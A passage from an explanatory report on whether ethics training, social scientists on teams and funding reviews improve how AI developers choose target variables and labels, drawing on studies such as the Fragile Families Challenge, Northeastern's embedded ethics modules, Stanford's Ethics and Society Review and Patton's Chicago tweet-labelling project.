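Participants who saw the warning and chart included an average of 1.12 of the three sensitive features in their models, compared with 2.35 for those who didn't. The researchers also measured each model's equal opportunity gap, which is the largest difference between groups in the share of approved applicants whom the model also marks for approval. The gap averaged 4.7 percentage points with the warning and chart and 14.2 without them. Participants found both versions of the tool about equally easy to use. Those who saw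 the warning and chart thought their models slightly less acceptable for real decisions, even though the models were fairer by this measure, but the difference in acceptability may be due to chance.

A single sentence and a simple chart were therefore enough to change what non-experts did, even under time pressure. The experiment can't show which one worked, because participants received both or neither. The results also don't compare accuracy, so it is unclear how much performance participants gave up.

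Removing sensitive features is sometimes the wrong response, as the cases from medicine show. This tool's chart required each applicant's race, gender and ethnicity, so the information was at least still available for checking.

A bigger problem is that the target was the lenders' own past decisions. As with the invented school, a fairness check based on the same records could not reveal creditworthy applicants whom the lenders had wrongly rejected. The warning drew attention to the boxes that participants could tick, which did not include the target. Dong and colleagues also chose what to predict in the tasks they set. Participants could ask whether their model made equal errors in predicting income, but not whether low income was the best guide to who needed housing.

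### Do experts pick better variables?

If social scientists know what affects people's lives, their advice about which variables to use might improve predictions. Researchers at Princeton University created a good opportunity to test this by organising the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a long-running study of American children, most of them born to unmarried parents. Entrants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family was evicted and whether a caregiver lost a job. Valid predictions came from 160 teams.

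Some entrants surveyed experts and laypeople about which variables mattered for each outcome. Their predictions got worse when they used only the variables that people thought important. They also tried keeping all the variables and giving the model people's ratings as a guide, but the predictions were marginally worse than without the ratings. The entrants concluded that human advice was not obviously helpful, though they thought it might still improve predictions if used differently.

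Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2019) won for grades, grit (a measure of perseverance) and job loss, and describe their method in *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff*. They selected variables by automated methods, but MIT News reports that they also drew on "substantive knowledge of social science", so their success isn't clear evidence that software outperforms expertise.

Nobody predicted the outcomes well. The contest measured squared error, and the predictions by Rigobon and colleagues had an error at most 20% lower than giving every child the average value from the training data. The organiser Sara McLanahan suggested that either luck plays a major part in people's lives or "our theories as social scientists are missing some important variables" (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

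This result counts against the view that social scientists know which facts about a family best predict its future. We can conclude less from it about the advice that critics of AI teams want. Modern software can usually ignore a useless variable, so keeping one does little harm, but an expert who discards a useful one does real damage. The contest also rewarded only accuracy. An expert on schools might advise a team to drop suspensions from its model because some schools suspend Black pupils for conduct they forgive in others. If suspensions helped to predict the recorded outcome, following this advice would lower the team's score even if the advice was right.

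Social scientists had also made the most important choices before the contest began. They had spent years deciding what to ask the families, so the software searched among variables that experts already thought worth collecting. They had also defined the targets. The study counted a family as evicted if it had to leave for not paying rent or a mortgage, whether or not a court was involved. Other research counts only court-ordered evictions, but for any reason, so it leaves out a tenant whose landlord forced her out informally over unpaid rent. A housing researcher's advice would probably matter more for defining eviction than for choosing among 12,942 inputs, but the contest gave every team the same definition.

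### What the experimenters changed

The five experiments with developers or students differ in what the researchers varied and in what they left participants to decide.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What participants decided |
|---|---|---|
| Cowgill and colleagues | Data, awareness, technical guidance and rewards | How to build the model |
| Magalhães and colleagues | Nothing directly; they compared pairs by demographic mix | Which proposals to build |
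| Guo and colleagues | Tools | The target variable |
| Dong and colleagues | Awareness or tools | How to build and check the model |
| Li and Toxtli-Hernández | Awareness and tools | The features and the type of model |

None of these experiments varied the participants' fields of training or randomly assigned social scientists to teams. The survey of experts in the Fragile Families Challenge came closest to testing expertise, but the researchers fed the experts' opinions into a model and did not have them work with its developers.

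A direct test would start with teams of four computer scientists and randomly assign each team either a social scientist or a fifth computer scientist, so that team size could not explain the result. Every team would receive the same broad aim, the same records and several possible targets, including one that was convenient but flawed. Judges who didn't know which teams were mixed would then assess the teams' choices.

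The number of teams needed depends on how much difference a social scientist makes. Suppose 30% of ordinary teams and 50% of mixed teams would choose a sound target. Researchers would need about 93 teams of each kind, or 930 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. That is more than twice as many people as Cowgill and colleagues studied. But if the judges scored each target's relevance on a scale, and a social scientist raised the scores as much as the software's relevance list did in the study by Guo and colleagues, about 15 teams of each kind would be enough to detect the effect.

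## Ethics and equity training for developers

The reminders, guidance and short stories in those experiments were much briefer than a university course, which can spend a whole term on the social effects of computing. But only 33% of universities in a 2025 survey by Weichert and colleagues required such a course, according to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026).

### What a technical degree teaches about society

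Students also learn about society from what their technical courses leave out. Cech (2014), in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, followed engineering students at four American colleges to see how their concern for public welfare changed. She asked how much they cared about professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness, which included helping others in need. The students answered once a year for four years and again 18 months after graduation, according to EdTech Magazine (2013). Their concern declined significantly during the degree. According to UNC Charlotte's *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*, it did not recover among those who took engineering jobs.

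According to *Currently reading Cech (2014)* (Glessmer, 2025), Cech partly blames three beliefs that engineering programmes pass on to students: that social questions are not real engineering, that social skills are worth less than technical ones, and that existing social structures are fair. The third belief could directly affect how a developer reads data. Someone who assumes that the invented school treats all its students fairly has less reason to wonder whether group B's nine requests for help mean less need.

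All 326 people in the study were engineering students, so part of the decline may be common to students in general. Cech found that commitment to public welfare was related to how much a programme emphasised ethical and social issues. But she relied on students' own perception of that emphasis, and students who care about ethics may notice more of it. The students had also all started college by 2008, before AI ethics was a common subject.

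By 2020, Fiesler, Garrett and Beard had analysed the syllabuses of 115 technology-ethics courses. Abdalla and colleagues report that most of these courses aimed to teach students to recognise ethical issues, assess them and make reasoned arguments. A student could do all of that without asking what a variable measures. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) criticises many teaching modules for relying on rare disasters, which make ethics look like an occasional concern. A student who has studied only disasters may not see ordinary work, such as choosing a target variable, as an ethical matter.

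Georgia Tech's *Surveys Show High Demand for Ethics in Computer Science Programs* reports that computer science staff typically teach the ethics in computing courses. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), which includes a study of American syllabuses, argues that many of these teachers have minimal training in ethics and that most of the courses support the status quo.

*You Can't Sit With Us* (Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei, 2021) makes the broadest version of this criticism. Raji and colleagues reviewed AI ethics syllabuses and published work on computing education, and concluded that the field practises an "exclusionary pedagogy". In their account, teachers reduce ethics to what suits computational methods and do not engage deeply with how other disciplines reach knowledge. For example, a student who learns to calculate three fairness metrics might conclude that fairness is something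 to calculate. Raji and colleagues want other disciplines to play a substantial part in the teaching. Their evidence shows what teachers planned, though, and students may have drawn other conclusions.

A later survey of students and professionals gives this worry some support. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), by Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, reports responses from 464 people in the United States with a computing education. Those who had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism were more confident that they could deal with ethical issues. But they also scored higher on "techno-solutionism", a scale that includes the statement that a large enough dataset can overcome any bias in how it was collected. A developer at the invented school who believed this might just collect more requests for help.

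The link with confidence (0.30, where 0 means no association) was stronger than the link with techno-solutionism (0.17). The link with valuing marginalised people's perspectives (0.08) could be due to chance. Padiyath and colleagues questioned each person only once, so people who took ethics courses may have differed from the others before taking them. Some respondents may also be optimists who expect both employers and software to solve problems.

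### Philosophers in the machine-learning class

A separate course gives ethics the most time, but it can suggest to students that ethics is separate from computing. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme instead has philosophers teach sessions inside technical courses, on ethical questions the material raises. Its founders consider it crucial that the computer science professors help design the sessions and take part in them. They also say such a programme needs money for teaching assistants and postdoctoral fellows.

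Northeastern University runs a cheaper version. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, describe how two permanent teachers, who belong to both philosophy and computer science, ran sessions in five courses in autumn 2021. Vance Ricks taught the module on fairness in a machine-learning course, in two sessions of 100 minutes each:

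1. Ricks introduced some recent controversies, such as an Amazon hiring algorithm that was biased against women.
2. In small groups, students listed what makes treatment fair and what makes an outcome fair. This introduced the difference between judging a procedure and judging the distribution it produces.
3. The groups played *Survival of the Best Fit*, an online game about designing a fair hiring procedure. The class then discussed whether any group's procedure was fair in both senses.
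4. Ricks lectured on sources of unfairness, including a system's purpose and how people collected its data, with examples such as COMPAS.
5. The second session began with the difference between legal and moral fairness. Ricks then explained how to identify everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly, and where their values conflict.
6. The class applied this to the game and to an imagined algorithm for university admissions.
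7. At home, groups wrote a full analysis of the admissions algorithm, which computer science teaching assistants marked using Ricks's criteria.

The module also covered reasons to reject some "perfectly" predictive software. A student who took those reasons seriously would be better prepared to question the school's model despite its perfect score.

### An exercise on target variables

*Fairness-aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* (Gala, Phillips-Brown et al., 2025) presents FairTargetSim, a free online exercise about choosing a target variable. The user imagines building a hiring algorithm and defines a "good" employee. The program contains real people's results on eleven cognitive tests, grouped into memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and behavioural restraint. The user sets how much each trait matters with five sliders, then repeats the process to create a second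 definition.

For each definition, the program calculates everyone's weighted average, randomly picks 100 people from the top 15% as "good" employees, and trains a model to find similar applicants. Charts then break down each model's selections by gender, age, education and nationality. Gala and colleagues say the differences are often large.

A hypothetical example with two traits shows why. Suppose a 60-year-old applicant scores 50 for speed and 90 for reasoning, and a 25-year-old scores 90 for speed and 60 for reasoning. If speed counts for 70% and reasoning for 30%, the older applicant gets 62 and the younger one 81. With the weights reversed, the older applicant leads 78 to 69. If older people tend to be slower, moving one slider changes how many of them the model selects.

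The FairTargetSim exercise teaches one lesson about variables well, but it assumes that cognitive tests can identify good employees, which is the bigger question about construct validity. Because the selection is random, some of the difference between two models could be due to chance. Students also may not apply the lesson to their own projects. Tran and Fiesler (2024) found that computing students regarded group projects as unrealistic, which affected how willing they were to consider ethics in them. Gala and colleagues leave to future studies the question of whether FairTargetSim changes how people develop algorithms.

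### What students say afterwards

Evaluations of ethics teaching mostly measure attitudes and confidence. Kopec and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed students before the Northeastern modules and again within two weeks afterward. They kept 189 of the 416 students, excluding those who, for example, missed the sessions or rushed through the questions. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

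| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Any design choice that is fully legal is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 |

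The last statement is a check, because no ethics module can change what a student wanted before enrolling. But agreement with it rose by 0.08, as much as agreement that designers should consider moral implications. Only the changes in the first and third statements were clearly larger than this noise. The statement about other disciplines matters most for the criticism of AI teams, and its rise could be due to chance. But 61% of students already strongly agreed with it, so the average had little room to rise.

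No comparison group took the same courses without the modules. Students also rated the modules, giving 4.13 to the statement that they had become better at noticing ethical implications. They gave only 2.58 to the statement that the module had improved their programming, so they were not simply agreeing with everything.

Evaluations elsewhere had similar results. At Harvard, according to Abdalla and colleagues, 85% of students agreed that a session had increased their interest in the moral issues it covered. At the University of Toronto, the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* reports that two modules in a programming course significantly increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in raising ethical issues. A follow-up study found that extra modules in the same term did not increase confidence further. Scores fell between terms and recovered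 when students took another module, so the effect of a single session seems to fade.

*Starting with DEI and Ethics* (2026) evaluates a separate first-year course on ethics and on diversity, equity and inclusion. Over three years, 451 students answered surveys before and after the course. Afterwards, they recognised the importance of these subjects more and understood substantially better how the subjects relate to technical work. The surveys covered only students who took the course, so it is unclear how much of this change would also have happened in other first-year courses.

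A student can leave any of these courses with better attitudes and still choose a bad proxy. *Psychological Measurement Of Technology Ethics Education Using The REGAIN Empirical Framework* (2025) notes that most evaluations of technology-ethics teaching measure only how well students reason in the abstract. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) says the embedded-ethics movement's deepest claim is that graduates will reason ethically about the systems they build. Its authors know of no test of that claim for courses in the theory of computing.

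Randomised tests of ethics training are feasible. *Ethics vs. Abstraction* (2024) randomly assigned 85 students to learn a data-sorting method through either an ethical story or bare numbers, to compare their technical learning and ability to spot ethical issues. The same design could end by asking participants to choose between two target variables.

### What happens at work

Few evaluations have followed students into jobs. The Toronto team did so by asking students about ethical situations during work placements, and some said the modules had helped. The researchers consider these results suggestive and want further study.

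In a larger survey, *Learning to prioritize the public good*, Cech and Finelli (2024) asked a representative sample of practising US engineers of all kinds where they had learned about their responsibilities to the public. Goldenkoff and Cech, in *Are tomorrow’s engineers ready to face AI’s ethical challenges?*, put the sample at over 500. Engineers with formal training in these responsibilities at university were 30% more likely than others to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have acted on one. These figures are relative, so if 10% of untrained engineers had acted, about 15% of trained ones would have.

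Training at work had comparatively little effect. In the University of Michigan College of Engineering's *Educating People-First Engineers* (2024), Cech suggests that companies face pressure not to offer training that would lead engineers to question their work. If she is right, workplace workshops may fail because employers leave such material out, and workshops that included it could do more. The survey relies on memory, and engineers who care about ethics may be more likely to remember both the lessons and the incidents.

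The findings on job searches are less encouraging. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from universities that required some ethics teaching. Of six considerations in choosing a job, respondents ranked pay highest, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns lowest, at 5.01. Some respondents had applied to a company connected with a practice that worried them. After being told this, only 55% of them said they were less likely to apply there.

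Abdalla and colleagues had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so the students might have cared even less without it. Many students also feared unemployment. Accepting a job at a large company is different from choosing a poor proxy variable once there, and someone who applies despite misgivings may later object to such a proxy.

### Race and gender in a health-AI glossary

Equity training for medical AI has to be more specific about variables, because patient records contain so many facts about identity. The US National Institutes of Health set up the AIM-AHEAD consortium in 2021 to promote health equity and a more diverse research workforce in AI. *Developing Ethics and Equity Principles, Terms, and Engagement Tools* (Hendricks-Sturrup, Simmons and colleagues, 2023) describes how the consortium's ethics group wrote a glossary for developers and researchers. The group had about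 50 members from medicine, computing, law, social science and other fields. They discussed 28 terms and chose 12 by repeated polling and ranking.

The group considers race, sex and gender "particularly problematic as variables" because people often think they reflect mainly genetic or physical differences, when discrimination and history have strongly influenced them. The glossary defines race as a social construct or assumption based on patterns in language, lifestyle and health beliefs and on traits such as skin tone, regardless of genetic ancestry. A developer who had learned this definition would have good reason to question why an equation for kidney function included race.

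The glossary defines gender identity as a person's own sense of being male, female or something else. It can change, and it is not acceptable to determine another person's gender identity from their clothing, speech or personality. A team that followed this rule could not fill gaps in a gender column by having software guess from patients' photographs. It would also have to consider whether an entry from ten years ago was still right.

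Other definitions would help a developer less. The definitions of race and ethnicity overlap, since both refer to language, lifestyle and health beliefs. The glossary defines fairness as an "intent" to promote non-discrimination and representation. Taken literally, this would make a discriminatory model fair if its builders meant well. The definition of equity refers to "progressive outcomes", which some developers would dispute on political grounds.

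The group also wrote five principles, which include building trust with communities and creating systems with them. One provision is that researchers should limit computational methods that replace data they could get only by working closely with a community. Hendricks-Sturrup and colleagues expect to keep revising the glossary. They do not test whether developers who learn it choose different variables.

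### What a few hours can teach

The Northeastern module on fairness took three hours and twenty minutes of class time, whereas Philip Agre needed years to learn to read non-technical work on its own terms. A short module probably cannot give a developer the judgement that a sociologist acquires through years of fieldwork and criticism from colleagues.

Defenders of short courses can reply that developers don't need all of that judgement. A teacher can explain in an hour why developers should ask who is missing from the records, and that question would have been the right first step at the invented school. Finding out why group B rarely asks for help is harder, and a developer who has learned only the question may settle for the first plausible answer.

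*Beyond case studies* (2023) argues that data science students need social theory as well as ethical principles and cases. It points out that prominent critics of AI drew on their knowledge of society. One took a doctorate in sociology, Joy Buolamwini knew the history of anti-Black racism, and Cathy O'Neil had been an organiser in the Occupy Wall Street movement. Buolamwini trained in computing and O'Neil in mathematics, so a social-science degree isn't the only way to gain such knowledge. But neither of them got it from a short module, and a few famous critics are weak evidence of what ordinary students would do after reading social theory.

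A more modest aim is to teach developers when to ask for help. When Northeastern students rated four benefits of the modules, they gave the lowest score, 3.88, to the statement that they would be better able to find the help they needed with ethical concerns.

### Whether developers can act on it

*Behavior Matters* (Dong, Patil and colleagues, 2024) applies a psychological model in which people need capability, opportunity and motivation to change their behavior. A course can improve capability and perhaps motivation, but opportunity, in the form of time, data and authority, comes mostly from the employer. CarCorp's data scientists already knew which variable they wanted, and a course on equity would not have persuaded car dealers to share their decisions.

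Weaver (2026) interviewed working data scientists for *Beyond technical fixes*, which argues that training focused on personal virtue or professional codes cannot deal with structural harms. She wants courses to address power and social justice too. Such courses might help developers understand why a client prefers a certain target, though they would not give developers the right to overrule the client.

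The objection about authority applies more to how a system is used than to how it is designed. Abdalla and colleagues cite interviews by Widder and colleagues in which software engineers' ethical concerns were typically about how others would use the technology, which the engineers had little influence over, and less often about its design. Developers often choose features, check labels and compare error rates themselves, and training seems more likely to improve those decisions than the choice of a system's purpose.

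Some courses try to prepare students for conflict with an employer. At Michigan, Cech and Finelli teach engineering students about whistleblowing and writing opinion articles. A class can also correct the mistaken belief that few others share one's concerns, which keeps people quiet. In the survey by Abdalla and colleagues, 22% of respondents were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought that people in their field generally felt that way. A developer who knows that colleagues share her doubts about a variable may find it easier to raise them in a meeting.

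People other than developers could also take such a course. Gala and colleagues designed FairTargetSim for managers and others without technical training, as well as developers, because managers often set a system's goal without knowing how much the definition of a target affects its results. The officials who wrote the Dutch employment agency's requirements could have asked bidders how well their systems worked for different groups. An afternoon using FairTargetSim might have done more good in that case than a term-long ethics course for the winning firm's programmers.

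## Social scientists inside development teams

Instead of training developers in social science, an organisation can bring in social scientists. It can do this in several ways, which differ in how early the social scientists learn about a variable and what they can do about it.

| Arrangement | When it usually begins | What the social scientist can change | What she can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the team | While colleagues choose the target, if the employer hires her in time | The target, features, labels and tests | Nothing alone, unless her job includes the decision |
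| Separate research group | Often once a product has users | What managers know about its effects | Nothing without managers' support |
| Outside adviser | Whenever the team asks | Whatever the team chooses to adopt | Nothing |
| Review before funding | After the proposal but before the work | The research plan | The money, if the funder agrees |

Even a full member of the team may have no say in what its model predicts. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes who decides what on a typical product team. The product manager chooses which user problems to work on next. Data scientists choose the measure of success, what the model predicts and the score at which the system acts. Engineers can end a proposal by judging it too expensive to build. User researchers, whose work is closest to a social scientist's, report on what people need, but their findings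 often don't reach the decisions they were meant to inform.

Yoo and colleagues, who work in a school of social work, want social workers to become product managers. They are promoting their own profession, but the roles they describe would suit a sociologist or an economist equally well. They also conclude that developers of digital mental health tools consult clinicians without letting them make decisions. In a review they cite, clinicians had helped with 17 of 24 such tools. The review also found that none of the tools' users had the power to make decisions, but that finding is about users, so it is weaker evidence about clinicians.

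### Stanford's review before funding

American universities already review research that involves people, but federal rules tell their review boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the results. A team that trains a model on existing records may never come before a board at all. In 2020 Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review to cover risks to society, and made it a condition of some AI research grants. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain how it worked in its first year:

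1. Applicants wrote a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their project posed to society, to groups within it and to other countries. They also had to explain how the design of the research would reduce those risks, and how they would find any expertise they lacked.
2. The funder picked the proposals it wanted to support on their merits.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each of these, one from roughly the same field and one with a different perspective. The panel included anthropologists, sociologists and political scientists as well as philosophers, doctors and computer scientists.
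4. The panel either passed the proposal or asked the applicants to respond to its concerns, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel made its recommendation and the funder released the money. The funder kept the final say.

In one case, the panel questioned the training target of AI tutors planned by a group from computer science, education and psychology. It pointed out that software rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those likely to drop out, who are often poor. The invented school's model neglected group B in much the same way. The researchers replied that preventing this was one of the project's aims, and promised to work with experts on educational equity throughout. The panel accepted this promise and did not require a different target.

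The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. In 26 of the small proposals it raised a risk the applicants had not mentioned, but it suggested a possible collaborator in only two.

According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, 58% of surveyed researchers with small grants felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. With so few respondents, the true figure could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Interviews suggest a smaller effect. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change they had made, and six expected changes later because their projects had barely begun. Five reported no change. The last said the panel's points might have made a difference but concerned data the project had already collected.

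The changes that Bernstein and colleagues describe concern privacy, misuse and work with local experts, not the choice of variables. One engineer was considering reorganising a whole project on buildings and well-being around privacy. Another interviewee said that "as a psychologist" they had been unaware of some of the ethical implications of AI work, and that the requirement had led them to talk to their co-applicant. A social-science degree evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will notice such problems.

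The evaluation had no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. All survey respondents said they would go through the review again, but those whose proposals passed immediately had done little more than write a statement and read some comments. Several wanted more help, and a medical researcher complained that the panel raised concerns without helping to decide whether a project's benefits outweighed them.

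The review has since grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up as a risk in 80% of the institute's projects, and the exclusion of affected communities in 26%. These figures count risks foreseen in project plans, not faults in finished systems.

Reviewers can also intervene when researchers submit a paper for publication. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that in 2021 the NeurIPS conference accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. By then, researchers have already chosen their data and finished their experiments. Ordinary grant applications come early enough to influence those choices, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that most funders ask about benefits, which gives applicants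 little reason to mention possible harm.

Stanford's panel is well timed, but it looks at a project again only once a year, so it would miss most of the small decisions through which data scientists change a target. It also has no leverage over a company, which doesn't need a university grant to build a commercial product. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could instead require a project to go through a similar review before it can hire staff.

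### Reading young people's posts in Chicago

At Columbia University, social workers took part in the daily work of building a system to detect signs of coming violence in the Twitter posts of young people involved with gangs in Chicago. The aim came from Desmond Patton, a professor of social work. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) describes plans for a tool that would help outreach workers scan more posts than they could read themselves and step in before a dispute got worse.

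*Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016) lists the original team as two young people from Chicago, Patton, two master's students in social work, three data scientists and two data science undergraduates. The young Chicagoans translated the tweets. The social workers used those translations to label examples for the software. They also tried to work out why each threatening post was written by looking at the author's profile and at events that might have prompted the post.

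This way of reading influenced what the software learned to predict. The team labelled "loss" as well as threats. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018) defines loss as a response to grief or trauma, or a mention of sadness or of the death or imprisonment of a friend or loved one. The category came from earlier qualitative research on how gang members used social media.

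Patton, Rambow and colleagues (2018), in *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth*, found that aggressive tweets increased in the two days after tweets about loss, which a dataset of threats alone could not have shown. *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals* gives the increases as 13% on the first day and 21% on the second. An outreach worker could therefore contact someone who was grieving before that person threatened anyone. The pattern doesn't prove that grief caused the aggression, and researchers have yet to establish how closely online aggression is related to violence on the street.

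### Who saw aggression

The project also provides a rare measurement of how labels differ between people trained in a social science and people who know the place. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022) had four people label the same 1,851 tweets, all with images. The tweets came from 173 users found through the contacts of Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old gang member who was killed in 2014.

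Two of the four were master's students in social work. They learned about the area's history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing twenty of the users online, and practised on 100 posts with feedback from an experienced annotator. The other two were local experts, a young man from the community and a woman who did outreach work for a violence-prevention organisation. The researchers wanted to learn from the local experts what counted as aggression, so they did not tell them what to look for.

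| Share of tweets with each label | Student 1 | Student 2 | Local expert 1 | Local expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

All four annotators labelled loss and substance use at broadly similar rates, but they differed on aggression, which at least one local expert saw in 23.6% of the tweets and at least one student saw in only 6.7%. The two pairs disagreed on 19% of the tweets, and in about 95% of those cases the local experts saw aggression and the students did not. By these figures, a model that reproduced the students' labels perfectly would score 100% on test data labelled by the students, but would miss about three-quarters of the tweets that the local experts considered aggressive.

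Hand gestures explain much of the difference. They appeared in 572 of the images, which accounted for roughly two-thirds of the disagreements about aggression. The local experts could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows loyalty, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. Neither student was more likely to see aggression when a picture contained a gesture. Hiring ten more students would probably not have helped, because they would have missed the distinction too.

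One local expert also knew that a handmade card in a photograph was of a kind people make in prison, and labelled the post as loss. Both experts saw at once that the faces in a drawing belonged to local rappers who had been killed. The students sometimes misread spellings, for example not realising that "asl" stood for "as hell".

Nobody can say for certain whose labels were right. Patton and colleagues suggest that the local experts may have marked more posts as aggressive because a missed threat could get someone they knew killed. The students may have marked fewer because they were wary of stereotyping young Black people. The local experts also disagreed with each other about 13.4% of the tweets, and admitted to sometimes choosing the wrong label by mistake. Which labels are better depends partly on who will use the system, because misreading a harmless post as a threat may lead to an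 awkward conversation with an outreach worker or an arrest by a police officer.

The team built some of this context into software. Its classifier for aggression and loss worked better when it used the emotions and content of a user's recent posts, and a word list derived from the language of similar users. Another model learned to predict which posts the students and local experts would label differently. After only 50 examples, it reached an F1 score (a common measure of classifier performance) of about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for a simple baseline. A team could use such a model to decide which posts to send to local experts.

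The students had social-science training and weeks of preparation, but they still missed what the gestures meant. Local knowledge changed the labels, and the social scientists made that knowledge part of the system. A researcher with a doctorate in clinical psychology interviewed the local experts about their reasons, and the students raised wider ethical questions about labelling these posts at all. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (2022) describes how the project also gave formerly gang-involved young people a part in developing its language software. A programmer might also have thought of hiring local people, and there is no version of the project without social workers to compare it with. But the project is a good example of social scientists on a team influencing the variables while the work was under way.

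According to Packt Hub (2019), Patton has argued that social workers and technical staff should decide together which concepts to analyse, how to frame them and how to examine a system's errors. He could insist on this because he ran his project, but most social scientists who join a company could not.

### Four teams in a software company

The Brazilian and Portuguese study by de Souza Santos and colleagues covers more typical workplaces. The four teams it studied were building a sign-language translator, predictive models for an oil and gas company, a system that used language models in education, and face recognition for a cosmetics firm. The researchers sorted the benefits of diversity that people described into six categories, including noticing bias, empathy with users and better decisions.

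One participant's team had revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo and other visible skin conditions, whom standard models had failed to represent. Another warned that even a structured ethics review could become superficial without real diversity. Others spoke of involving subject specialists, who may not be social scientists.

Nobody mentioned conflict, although other research on mixed software teams has often found it. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given socially acceptable answers. The interviews weren't anonymous, and they asked about reducing bias, which presumably everyone favours. The paper also contains an error about the length of the interviews. It reports 4 hours and 49 minutes of recordings, with each interview lasting at least 23 minutes. Three of the 25 participants answered in writing, but at 23 minutes each, interviews with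 the other 22 would have taken more than eight hours.

### What gets in the way

In *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models*, Davies, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) blame some of the difficulty on differences between computer scientists and social scientists. The two groups use different vocabularies, and computer scientists gain prestige from conference papers, whereas many social scientists need journal articles. A sociologist who spends a year on a conference paper with engineers may find that it counts for little toward promotion. Davies and colleagues suggest that more AI conferences let authors present work that they can later publish in a journal. The career problem may also help explain why social scientists' share of AI writing about society has shrunk.

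Social scientists and engineers can misunderstand each other even over familiar words such as "unethical". Members of Stanford's panel disagreed about whether a faulty method was an ethical matter. Sociologists tend to think it can be, because wrong findings may mislead policymakers. A sociologist who calls a proxy unethical may mean that it measures the wrong thing, but an engineer may take this as an accusation of prejudice.

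Advice is harder to follow when it comes late. Yoo and colleagues cite research showing that correcting a requirement costs much more late in development than early on. A social scientist who first sees a model when it is ready for testing may be right about the target but fail to persuade the team, because changing it would mean collecting new data. If she had joined earlier, following the same advice might have taken only one meeting.

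Status also matters. Stanford's panel kept its first comments anonymous so that reviewers would not damage relations with colleagues. A junior anthropologist at a company has more to lose than those reviewers, who were professors with secure positions. Yoo and colleagues also cite interviews showing that the influence of staff who check products for fairness depended on support from the rest of the organisation.

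Research at Facebook and Instagram shows what can happen without that support. Davies and colleagues recount that internal studies found simple changes to the recommendation software, which selected posts to keep people engaged, that could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health. The companies closed the teams that had done the research and never adopted the changes at scale, because the changes also reduced advertising revenue.

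This is a dispute about a target variable. Engagement is easy to record and brings in money, but it is a poor measure of whether a teenager is better off for having seen a post. According to Davies and colleagues, the researchers included both social scientists and machine-learning experts, so a team with the right mix of skills had already found at least part of an answer. Davies and colleagues tell the story second-hand to argue that companies need social science, and they acknowledge that evidence on whether social media causes mental illness is limited. If their account is accurate, though, it is better evidence that incentives matter, because the company already had the experts and turned down their advice.

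Some regulators give a specialist formal responsibility. England's National Health Service requires both the makers of health software and the organisations that use it to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer. The officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration, and is accountable for the system's safety documents. Managers must fill the post, though they can still overrule the clinician. A similar post for a social scientist would be harder to define, because sociologists and anthropologists have no equivalent registration and it is less obvious what they would have to certify.

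### Philosophers and social scientists at AI companies

The leading AI companies have recently been hiring philosophers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) names four at Anthropic, including Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and five at Google DeepMind, including Iason Gabriel. In July it added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character", meaning how its models behave and what values they show. According to University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026), which summarises an article in The Economist, some companies offer philosophy students jobs before they graduate. Philosophers at these companies help shape how models reason, communicate and avoid manipulating people.

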